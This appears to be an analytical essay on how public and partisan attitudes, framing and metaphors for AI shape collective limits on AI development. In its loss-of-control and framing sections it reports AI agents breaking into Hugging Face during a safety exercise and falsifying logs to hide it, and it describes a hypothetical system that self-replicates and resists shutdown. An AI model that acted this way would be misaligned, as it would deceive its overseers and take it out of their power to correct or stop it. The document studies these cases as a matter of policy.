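# Public and Partisan Attitudes to AI Risk: How Perception and Framing Affect Collective Governance

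## Why attitudes might matter for joint limits on AI

Public attitudes to AI risk are the beliefs, feelings and policy preferences that ordinary people hold about the harm artificial intelligence might do. A central concern now is that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults in an Associated Press-NORC poll before the 2026 US midterm elections, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control.

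Binding limits shared by several companies or countries are nonetheless rare. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that promises internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight for advanced models. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI risks and open a channel for reporting incidents, but had not agreed to any limits. In November, countries extended United Nations talks on weapons that pick and attack targets without human control by two years. Those talks were already in their fourteenth year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). California's Senate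 Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both include duties for developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control, but neither limits how capable a system anyone may build.

Public attitudes are one possible explanation for this gap. People may worry about AI but disagree about what should be done, or they may not want action strongly enough for politicians and companies to act together.

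### Loss of control and collective governance

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. It also reports that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents acted against their makers' wishes, but people found out and could still intervene, so the incident met only the first part of the definition. The severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves its top level for cases where corrective measures no longer work.

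In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a developer's reasons for taking that case seriously. He describes AI as "grown more than designed": engineers repeat a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing power, and they cannot fully describe the overall behaviour of the resulting system. They also lack a satisfactory theory of how values taught in training carry over to new situations. But experts' definitions of loss of control vary widely, so poll respondents and a legislator may have quite different events in mind when they use the words.

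Collective governance means limits on AI that work only if several companies, parties or countries accept them together. Many useful rules do not need this. A law that makes chatbots disclose that they are machines protects the people of one state whatever the neighbouring state does. But joint acceptance is essential to the proposal that Pachocki made in November 2026, described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would agree on common thresholds, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text), and would not cross them until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. If five developers kept to such a threshold and a sixth trained a model beyond it, the dangerous system that the limit was meant to prevent would exist, and the five would have fallen behind the sixth.

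The same holds between countries. Philippe Fauchet argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026) that if the United States adopts guardrails and China or Europe does not, the effort is "symbolic at best". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by carrying on, although all would be better off if everyone stopped.

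### A chain of five links

Public attitudes could affect joint limits on AI through a chain of five links: what people think AI is, how much they worry about it, how high they rank it among public problems, what they demand of politicians, and whether rivals can then agree. A change at one link has to produce a change at the next. Concern can fade at any link, so even if eight in ten people are worried at the start, their worry may have no effect on joint limits.

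When something goes wrong, a person who regards AI as a tool will look for a careless user, and a person who regards it as a company's product will look at the company. Only someone who sees it as an independent agent has much reason to ask whether anybody can stop it. If these perceptions matter, people who hold different ones should differ in how likely they think loss of control is and in the remedies they favour. If their judgements stay the same however AI is described, perceptions don't have this effect. One early result points that way, though on a narrow question. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), cites a 2018 survey, conducted four years before ChatGPT's release, in which Americans gave much the same answers about which applications used the technology whether the question referred to "AI", "robots" or both.

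Public worry would be the weak point for joint limits on AI if few people feared losing control of it, or if the fear disappeared when pollsters changed the question. The American figures are already evidence against the first possibility, but they are less informative about how deeply people feel the fear. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press when discussing the poll that his main concern was the possible loss of jobs, including his own. He mentioned the film "Terminator" when he talked about machines turning on people, and said he could do nothing to control where AI goes.

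Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people want politicians to deal with, as distinct from how worried they are about it. The Associated Press-NORC question cannot measure it, because respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under control. Better evidence would come from asking people to name the country's main problems unprompted, or from finding out which issue decides their vote. If legislators act mainly when control of AI rises in the public's ranking of issues, that would support the theory that salience matters. But plenty of technical regulation passes while hardly any voters are thinking about it. If limits on AI passed in the same way, that would be evidence against this link.

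For attitudes to lead to joint limits on AI, people also have to ask for something specific. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in early 2026 that government had done too little to regulate AI. But when Fox News asked voters who should oversee the technology, they split almost evenly among the industry, state governments and Congress. A politician can satisfy a demand for "more regulation" with nearly any measure. Dreksler and colleagues also report that the public supports regulation but has low to middling trust in technology companies and, often, in governments. If voters rewarded or punished candidates over a specific measure, that would suggest attitudes were producing specific demands. If lawmakers ignored a clear, united demand, that would suggest the obstacle was institutions or lobbying rather than the public.

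The last link is agreement between rival governments, which a government's own voters cannot secure alone because the other side has to sign too. Negotiators changing their positions when opinion at home changed would be evidence that public attitudes matter at this stage. Treaties signed while the public was indifferent, or refused while the public demanded them, would be evidence against this.

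### Frames, party cues and sorting

Politicians, companies and journalists can influence this chain by how they frame AI. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes some of its features and so affects how people judge it. Researchers distinguish two kinds of frame, and how to interpret an observed change of mind depends on which kind caused it.

An emphasis frame puts one consideration ahead of others. Before the September summit, President Donald Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and he has opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping spoke at the summit of keeping AI under human control. Rivalry and control are both real considerations, and a listener whose view shifts after hearing about one may just be weighing something they hadn't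 considered before.

An equivalence frame words the same facts differently. A researcher might tell one group that there is a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of AI, and another that there is a 90 percent chance of humans keeping it. Both statements give the same information, so any difference in the answers comes from the wording. The summit provided a rough example from real politics. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of one agreement, which are almost identical except that Washington announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing an "AI" dialogue. The example is rough because many readers take "superintelligence" to mean machines far more capable than people, and for them the two accounts describe different things.

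Frames compete with party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leaders stand that supporters use to form their own views. Following a cue takes less effort than studying the issue. Someone with no time to study AI can learn that the president opposes slowing it down and form a view from that alone. When enough people do this, the result is partisan sorting, in which opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership. Sorting can happen without anyone becoming more extreme or overall support changing. If a country has two equal parties and half of each wants a pause in AI development, support is 50 percent. Support is also 50 percent if everyone in one party wants the pause and no one in the other does, but then the pause lasts only until the next change of government. This is why the definition of collective governance should include parties as well as companies and countries.

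### Explanations that need no help from public opinion

Joint limits might be scarce for reasons that have little to do with attitudes. The most familiar is lobbying, where a few firms with a lot at stake can outweigh a majority whose members each care a little. Firms can also lobby for rules. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, dismissed a plan for mandatory oversight from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

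Geopolitics is a stronger rival explanation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, in part because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up. Robert Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (a Greek translation of a Foreign Affairs essay on slowing the AI race), likewise sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on the pace of development. In the weapons talks, most countries supported work towards a treaty, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. If a few powerful governments can stop an agreement, public opinion in other countries hardly matters, though opinion within those few might.

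Governments may also hold back because the risk is uncertain. Holden Karnofsky (2024) wrote in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that regulators may write bad rules and obstruct progress if they act early, but may tolerate high levels of risk if they wait. The incidents of 2026 have since removed much of the doubt about whether agents can act against their makers' wishes, but it remains unclear where a limit should lie. Pachocki's proposal left the first threshold unspecified.

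Katja Grace's short post *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026) questions the premise of all these explanations, that coordination is hard. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, points out that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk are racing to build AI, yet all four have called it a huge and imminent risk to humanity. She asks whether, if they decided together to pause, they really could not win over the other people they needed, or work out how to verify and enforce the deal. Xi is one of those people, and Grace suggests that for him to be an insuperable obstacle, he would have to refuse to talk to them, be beyond reason or incentives, want AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or want nothing they have. The post is mostly questions and proves nothing, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who call coordination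 infeasible, who now have to name the step that fails.

Five months later, the four moved partway towards joint limits. Amodei published a call for oversight on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction. Eleven weeks later there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) names several possible obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from Trump. Antitrust law may be another. Nicholas Felstead (2026) warned in Lawfare that it might prevent a coordinated pause, and by late September a lawsuit had accused four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman said that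 OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

This is at best a partial test of Grace's view. Public endorsements fall well short of the private, determined effort at a mutual pause described in the post, but they do show that agreement in principle among the four is not enough. If Grace is right about what a real effort would achieve, the public matters much less than the five-link chain implies. However, Amodei now argues that only law can make every developer comply, and voters would matter again if limits had to go through Congress.

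### What each kind of evidence can show

A survey records how people answer a particular wording at a particular moment. This is enough to describe their perceptions, worries and stated demands if the sample resembles the population, but often it may not. In their review, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18 percent of the 112 AI opinion studies they could classify used probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Selective reporting can also mislead. In a British government survey that they discuss, 28 percent of adults thought AI carried more risks than benefits, 14 percent thought the reverse, and 43 percent saw the two as equal. A headline writer could truthfully report that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one and leave out the largest group. Knowing people's opinions also doesn't tell us what they will do about them, and only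 7 percent of the survey questions in the review's database concerned behaviour.

In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns people to read different versions of a question or message. This makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference in their answers estimates the effect of the wording. In an invented example, 58 percent of people who read about a 10 percent chance of losing control favour a pause, against 50 percent of those who read about a 90 percent chance of keeping it, so the estimated effect is 8 points. With a thousand people in each group, a gap larger than about 4.4 points would occur only one time in twenty if the wording had no effect. Survey experiments are the best tool for testing whether perception changes worry, or worry changes demands. But participants typically read one message and respond within minutes, while a real campaign lasts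 months and the other party replies.

Neither method lets researchers observe rival governments signing or refusing to sign an agreement, so for that they have to compare AI with earlier technologies. These cases are few and differ in many ways at once, and because their outcomes are known, it is tempting to pick whichever suits the argument. Fauchet is encouraged that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation could explain that without any agreement. Amodei prefers the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers while leaving each side its deterrent. Those are closer to what a joint limit on AI would need, but inspectors could count missiles, and nobody has yet settled what they would count in a model.

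## Tool, agent or outsider: what people take AI to be

Whether people see AI as a tool or as an agent with its own aims affects how much their response to its risks depends on other countries. If the risk comes from careless users of a tool, each country can handle it through its own laws, as it does with cars. An agent that nobody can stop may spread beyond the country that built it, so worries about agents lead much more readily to limits agreed between countries.

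The Hugging Face break-in can support seeing AI as either a tool or an agent. Someone who saw OpenAI's agents as tools could ask who had designed the exercise so carelessly, while someone who saw them as agents could ask why they had tried to hide their activity. Both questions are reasonable, but designing a better exercise would address only the first.

People might also see AI as an outsider, an intelligent "them" that makes all of humanity feel like "us". That view might make rivals more willing to cooperate on joint limits.

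### "New guys" or a normal technology

*AI* (Grace, 2026), a short April post about cheap thinking and "new guys", separates two changes that people often discuss as one. The first is that thinking becomes an industrial product. Until recently, nearly all useful thinking came from human brains, so it was expensive and slow to scale up. It was also spread fairly evenly, since everyone has one brain and keeps some of its output for private purposes, such as working out which politicians serve their interests. AI makes thinking cheap and lets a few people command enormous amounts of it. This could happen even if AI is only a tool with no agenda of its own.

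The second change is the arrival of new "guys", Grace's word for agents that have their own goals and act in the world to advance them. Until now, the only way to make one that mattered strategically was to have a child, so their number could not change very fast. Companies can create AI agents very easily, and have a reason to, because an agent is worth more than a bundle of tools that a person has to operate. These agents would also be alien, since nobody understands well how their minds work or what they value.

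Grace doubts that any of these changes would threaten human extinction on its own, and thinks abundant thinking could be very good. She sees danger in the combination, where most of the new thinking ends up with agents whose values leave little room for human flourishing. Someone who thinks of AI only as a tool will expect an economic boom, and perhaps inequality, but that view gives them no reason to worry about losing control.

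By contrast, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too, so the word doesn't mean that AI is minor. They object to treating AI as a separate species. They explain in a footnote that they are discussing AI's place in society, and that whether it helps an individual user to think of a chatbot as an intern or a tutor is a separate question.

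Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the argument more simply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A long chain of causes lies between a more capable model and any effect on society, and the benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This gives people many places to intervene. Many of the limits on what AI can do also lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. One such limit is a bank's rule that two employees must approve a large payment.

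Their main evidence is historical. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference talk Narayanan gave in Seoul in July, describes what happened when electricity reached factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators, which did not work. It took 40 years to discover that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, and to rearrange buildings, training and labour law around the assembly line. Narayanan expects organisations to need decades to adapt to AI as well, even though models are improving rapidly and software engineers already use coding agents.

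This view leaves little room in policy for joint limits. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible, or bypasses the normal rule-making process. They would rather invest in resilience by spreading defences across society. They argue that controls on nuclear weapons were costly but at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rival states can match the best models within months. A shared cap on AI capabilities would count as extraordinary on their first test and possibly their second. A worried citizen who accepted their reasoning would ask for better-defended hospitals and power grids before a treaty.

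I find their argument more convincing about the economy than about control.

Companies may well take decades to reorganise their work, but an agent can escape supervision before they do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede a similar point about misuse, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The Hugging Face break-in didn't require commercial deployment either. People could still intervene, though, and Kapoor and Narayanan rely on that kind of external limit.

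The main dispute is whether such limits would hold against much more capable systems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects six of the pair's claims, including the claim that control is enough without alignment (making an AI's own aims fit human ones). Whether AI is an agent with its own aims matters a great deal if systems cleverer than the people who set the limits can get around them, and hardly at all otherwise.

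Narayanan allows that events could change his position. The 2025 guide held that the framework would survive even self-improving AI, but in Seoul he called it correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he said that threats to humanity's existence were among the valid worries. A participant in an online discussion, *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, also recalls him saying that a general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his assessment. So part of this disagreement is about forecasts, and the public can take a side without choosing a philosophy.

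### What Americans compared AI to

Few people outside the field have read either argument. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary Americans for metaphors to find out how they picture AI. They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, with about a thousand in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." in their own words, after reading that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. The researchers blocked pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. After these and other exclusions, 11,790 usable metaphors remained.

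A language model turned each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering program then sorted about 80 percent of the answers into 50 groups, which the researchers merged by hand into 20. For example, they put "a chef combining ingredients" and "stringing together ideas" in a group named "synthesizer". They then added leftover answers to the nearest group if the match was close enough. The merging involved judgement, so another team might have grouped the answers differently. The "robot" group, for instance, includes both the Terminator and a machine that "tries to think".

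No single picture dominated. The commonest were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). The counts that Cheng and colleagues give for each group also allow a rough sorting by whether the thing in the metaphor can act for itself:

| What people compared AI to | Groups of metaphors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| An object | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror | 35% |
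| A being that can act | Assistant, robot, genie, child, teacher, friend, animal, god, folklore character, thief | 33% |
| Something hard to place | Brain, synthesizer, shaper of the future, lifeform, unexplored realm | 22% |
| Nothing that fitted a group | None | 10% |

Nearly equal numbers of answers described AI as an object and as a being. But most of the beings were helpers or dependants, and few had the independent aims that Grace has in mind. Only 2 percent of answers were in the "lifeform" group, which the researchers describe as potentially growing beyond human control. Another 1 percent compared AI to a god, and 57 people, or 0.5 percent, called it a thief. Seeing AI as human-like is evidently different from seeing it as an independent agent, since an assistant is very human-like but does what you ask.

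The picture became more human-like over the period. To measure this, the researchers had a language model estimate how likely a human pronoun would be in place of "AI" in each metaphor:

human-likeness = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

The metaphor "AI is a teacher" scores above zero, and so counts as human-like, because "He is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". To measure warmth and competence, the researchers compared each answer with 6,180 words that earlier researchers had linked to those qualities. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent and average warmth by 41 percent, while competence fell by 8 percent. Metaphors describing AI as a teacher, friend or assistant became more common, while those describing it as a computer or search engine became less common.

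These trends rest on only twelve monthly points, so a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The correlation for human-likeness (0.80) is well above that threshold, while those for warmth (0.62) and competence (−0.60) are only just above it, so the change in human-likeness is the best supported of the three findings.

The metaphors also helped to predict who trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the twenty metaphors raised this to 15 percent, and adding warmth, competence and human-likeness raised it to 21 percent. For willingness to adopt AI, the same additions raised the figure from 10 to 18 percent. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. But the best single predictor was how often someone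 used AI, and regular use may well produce friendly metaphors rather than the reverse. Each person answered only once, so the data can't show which came first.

Seeing AI as human-like can go with either more or less trust in it. Women and older people both gave more human-like metaphors than men and younger people did, but women trusted AI less than men did, while older people trusted it more than younger people did. A campaign that persuaded people to see AI as more like a person could therefore raise their trust in it, lower it or leave it unchanged.

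Cheng and colleagues related the metaphors to trust and adoption, but not to policy preferences such as support for joint limits. Trust and adoption are also different from fear of losing control. They cite earlier experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" infecting a city favoured rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". Metaphors could affect policy preferences on AI in a similar way, although city crime is a familiar problem with familiar remedies and AI is not.

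The sample matched the US population closely on age, gender, ethnicity and education, though people who sign up for paid online surveys probably know more about technology than most Americans. A bigger limitation is that the last answers date from August 2024, before agents came into common use, so the figures mostly reflect how Americans pictured chatbots. Since then, agents could have strengthened the image of AI as a helpful assistant, or incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could have damaged it.

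### Would an outsider unite people?

On a walk during the 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help the United States if aliens attacked it. Gorbachev said it would. The psychologist Felicitas Flade tells this story in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology before describing her experiments on common enemies.

Such experiments draw on social identity theory, which holds that people take part of their identity from the groups they belong to and favour those groups. Even when researchers divide strangers by the toss of a coin, each side rates its own members more highly and gives them more money. An out-group is a set of beings that people regard as "them" and not "us", and its boundary can move. According to the common in-group identity model, people treat outsiders better once they see both sides as part of a larger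 group. Humanity is the largest such group, but it has no obvious out-group.

Flade and two colleagues tested whether a shared threat makes people less likely to sort others by group. Participants saw several speakers, some Black and some White in one version, along with statements about either daily life or a common threat such as terrorism or disease. They then tried to recall who had said what. Someone who often confuses one Black speaker with another, but seldom with a White speaker, is sorting people by race. Participants made fewer such mistakes when the speakers discussed a threat. The same happened with men and women, and with Jewish and Arab speakers discussing the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. But the threats were human or biological, and mistakes about who said what don't show whether people would cooperate.

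*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tests whether people become less prejudiced against each other when robots are the outsiders. Realistic group conflict theory, which traces hostility to competition for scarce resources, predicts that robots will make people more prejudiced, because immigrants and locals will compete for the remaining jobs. The common in-group model predicts that robots will make people less prejudiced, because even large differences between people look small beside the difference between a person and a machine. The paper's six studies, with 3,312 participants in total, mostly supported the common in-group model.

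The first was a survey, in which people who were more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about immigrants and about other races, religions and sexual orientations. This is weak evidence because, before their main analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from that person's answers, so anyone who rated robots above their own average had to rate something else below it.

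The experiments are better evidence. In one, participants read a news article arguing either that robots were taking over human jobs or that they were a fad. Those who read about the takeover objected to an average of 0.38 out of four out-groups as neighbours, compared with 0.59 for those who read about the fad. In another, participants rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as their doctor, boss or child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and they rated the human out-groups nearly 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. In a third, participants handed out bonuses in an imaginary town. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers when the town was all human, and $1.29 less when robots lived there too.

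Jackson and colleagues explain these results by "panhumanism", a feeling of closeness to all other people. The last study supports this explanation, since people who read that robots might soon be marrying humans and running for office felt closer to humanity and rated out-groups about 5 points higher. The fifth study fits less well, because writing a short essay about the robot workforce led people to identify with roughly one more human group but did not make them less prejudiced overall. The researchers suspect that an absorbing new measurement task interfered.

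There may be a simpler explanation. Rating a robot as a possible son-in-law adds a new low point to the scale, so any human looks better by comparison. The prompt in the last study also asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots spread, which is a strong hint about the expected answer. The essay task and the news article had neither feature. The essay task produced no overall effect, and the article's effects were borderline significant. Across all six studies, the average effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

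Jackson and colleagues also found the opposite pattern outside the laboratory. Across 37 countries over 42 years, people became more openly prejudiced where automation grew fastest, partly because unemployment rose.

*Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025, Acta Psychologica Sinica) adds to the contrary evidence. All eight of its studies linked feeling threatened by robots with less willingness to help, though in some cases only for certain recipients. The largest, a survey of 27,901 people in 28 European countries, deserves the least weight because it assigns everyone in a country the same national figure for giving, and that figure closely follows national income (a correlation of 0.81). One of the two threat scores has a correlation of −0.125 with giving, and adjusting for income alone would shrink it to about −0.05.

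Their experiments are harder to dismiss. A threatening video or writing task made people less willing to help, and the researchers traced this to collective anxiety, a worry people feel on behalf of their group. In a study of 161 people, those who felt threatened did less when asked to write letters of encouragement to people in need. The most relevant experiment, with 400 participants, used a news page modelled on the one from Jackson's team. Threat made participants less willing to help members of an out-group but did not change how they treated their own group, which is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if threat fostered a common human identity.

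Jackson's team had already suggested one way to reconcile such results. People who picture robots as a social group, such as humanoid workers in a factory, may feel they have more in common with other humans, while those who picture an economic change, such as self-checkout tills, may see only more competition for jobs. Workers who don't know that a machine replaced them may even blame immigrants. This could explain the results from the 37 countries, but it explains less well why similar news pages led to opposite results.

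A likelier reason is that the two teams measured different things. People give up nothing when they approve of an immigrant as a doctor or hand out an imaginary town's money. Helping takes time or effort, which a frightened person may save for their own group even while feeling close to humanity in general. Xu and colleagues therefore came closer to the problem of joint limits, where a country has to give something up and trust an outsider to do the same. But neither team asked supporters of rival parties or citizens of rival countries to accept a rule together, and both studied robots rather than the AI people now use through a screen.

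### An out-group with owners

Real AI systems have owners, whereas robots in experiments usually don't. LaserSETI's *AI Has A Neat Trick. But SETI Can Do It Better* uses this to argue against expecting AI to unite people. LaserSETI looks for signs of civilisations beyond Earth, and the article argues that finding one would bring humanity together because no country or company could claim it. AI is only a "partial out-group" because it comes from inside human society. Every major system has investors, users and critics, so arguments about AI soon become arguments about companies and governments.

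The reasoning is plausible, although it comes from a blog post written with AI's help and without data, by someone promoting a search for aliens. It is hard to see why AI would create a sense of common identity between a truck driver who expects it to take his job and an investor who expects it to fund her retirement. Attitudes to AI's owners seem to matter too. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that Americans who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions.

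Flade's experiments limit this argument, because a threat evidently doesn't have to come from outside humanity to have some effect. Discussing the threats of terrorism and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict made participants sort one another less by group, even though terrorists have human supporters and the conflict has people with a stake on both sides.

LaserSETI allows one exception, an AI that truly escapes human control. Nobody would own it in any useful sense, so it would be a complete outsider. By then, however, the limits meant to prevent the escape would have failed. If ownership is what stops people from uniting against AI, they will have a common enemy only once it is too late for joint limits to prevent the escape.

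### The "nerdy tools" conjecture

Another possible reason AI hasn't become a common enemy is that it seems nerdy. People associate it with code, mathematics and office software, and may find it hard to fear the way they would fear an army. Or they may see it as a subject for specialists, even if AI frightens them.

This is a conjecture. Neither Jackson's team nor Xu's tested it, Flade's threats did not include AI, and Cheng and colleagues did not measure nerdiness. The metaphors in Cheng's study partly fit it, since people are unlikely to see a calculator or a library as an enemy. But people also compared AI to gods, genies and the Terminator, and most Americans in the Associated Press-NORC poll wanted AI kept under human control. If nerdiness does hold back a reaction, it probably affects how people act on their worry more than whether they worry.

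An experiment could test this directly. Four groups would read about an AI system with the same abilities, which copies itself to outside computers and resists attempts to shut it down. For two groups, the text would use jargon, version numbers and photographs of programmers. For the other two, it would describe the system as a military rival that makes plans and gains ground. In each pair, one group would learn that a company owns the system and profits from it, and the other that nobody controls it any longer. A fifth group would read about hostile human hackers causing the same damage, to show how people react to an ordinary enemy.

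Participants would then rate how nerdy, capable and threatening the attacker seemed, and how close they felt to humanity as a whole. Each would then receive a few dollars and could keep the money or put some of it into a fund for monitoring AI, which would go ahead only if a supporter of the other party also contributed. The researchers would need about 230 people in each group they compare to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in Jackson's studies. For an effect half that size they would need about 930, and the larger number is wiser because later studies often find smaller effects than the first ones did.

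The conjecture predicts that the jargon-filled version will seem less threatening and attract smaller contributions, even though readers judge the system equally capable. If they judge it less capable, the jargon has hidden the danger, and nerdiness may have nothing to do with it. If the military version frightens people but they contribute no more than before, nerdiness can help explain a lack of alarm but not a lack of cooperation. If contributions depend on who owns the system and not on how it is presented, LaserSETI's explanation is better.

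## AI risk as a technology-industry cause

Some of the best-known warnings about AI come from the people who sell it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* lists Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among its endorsers. If people's attitudes to AI's owners affect how they see AI, those attitudes probably also affect how they receive the owners' warnings.

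### How a listener discounts a warning

A listener who hears a technology executive warn about AI first notices who is speaking, then infers a motive. The executive may want to make the product sound powerful, may be seeking regulatory capture, or may enjoy sounding important. The listener then lowers either their belief in the danger or their support for the proposed remedy. These reactions are separate, so someone can think Sam Altman exaggerates and still want the government to regulate his company, or can believe him and reject a rule because he helped write it.

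How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger:

odds after the warning = odds before × [ P(warning if danger) / P(warning if no danger) ]

Suppose a listener starts with a 10 percent belief that the danger is real. A warning from a scientist who would give it 80 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, should raise that belief to about 31 percent. If the warning comes from an executive who would give it 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 70 percent of the time if it weren't, the belief should rise only to about 11 percent. A warning that carried no information should leave the belief at 10 percent rather than lower it, so people who conclude that a self-serving warning must be false have discounted it too far.

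Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest that the messenger matters. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in which participants used a dial to react to a script as they heard it. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the researchers replaced their warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard, and catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to them. The break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, and people could take it seriously without trusting an executive's forecast. However, the researchers also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds and did not assign people to versions at random, so they did not isolate the effect of the messenger.

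In the July groups, participants also backed all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch".

When the extinction statement first appeared, distrust of the people behind it was not a common reason for rejecting it. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans who disagreed with the statement to explain why. The most common reasons were that other problems mattered more (36 percent), that AI would not cause extinction (23 percent) and that it was not a threat yet (22 percent). The researchers did not list the signatories' motives among the themes, although participants were asked to judge the statement rather than the executives behind it.

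### The case that warnings serve the industry

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about a future catastrophe so that today's documented harms look small. Kayser-Bril, who is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decision-making, considers this a new method. He compares it with that of American tobacco executives, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry never did what AI companies are doing, and always played down the danger from its reactors.

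Much of Kayser-Bril's evidence concerns timing. He says that US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them kept to it. By September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction warning and, seconds later, praising voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

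This sequence is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could explain much of it, because it gave both politicians and executives a reason to think about more powerful systems. Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.
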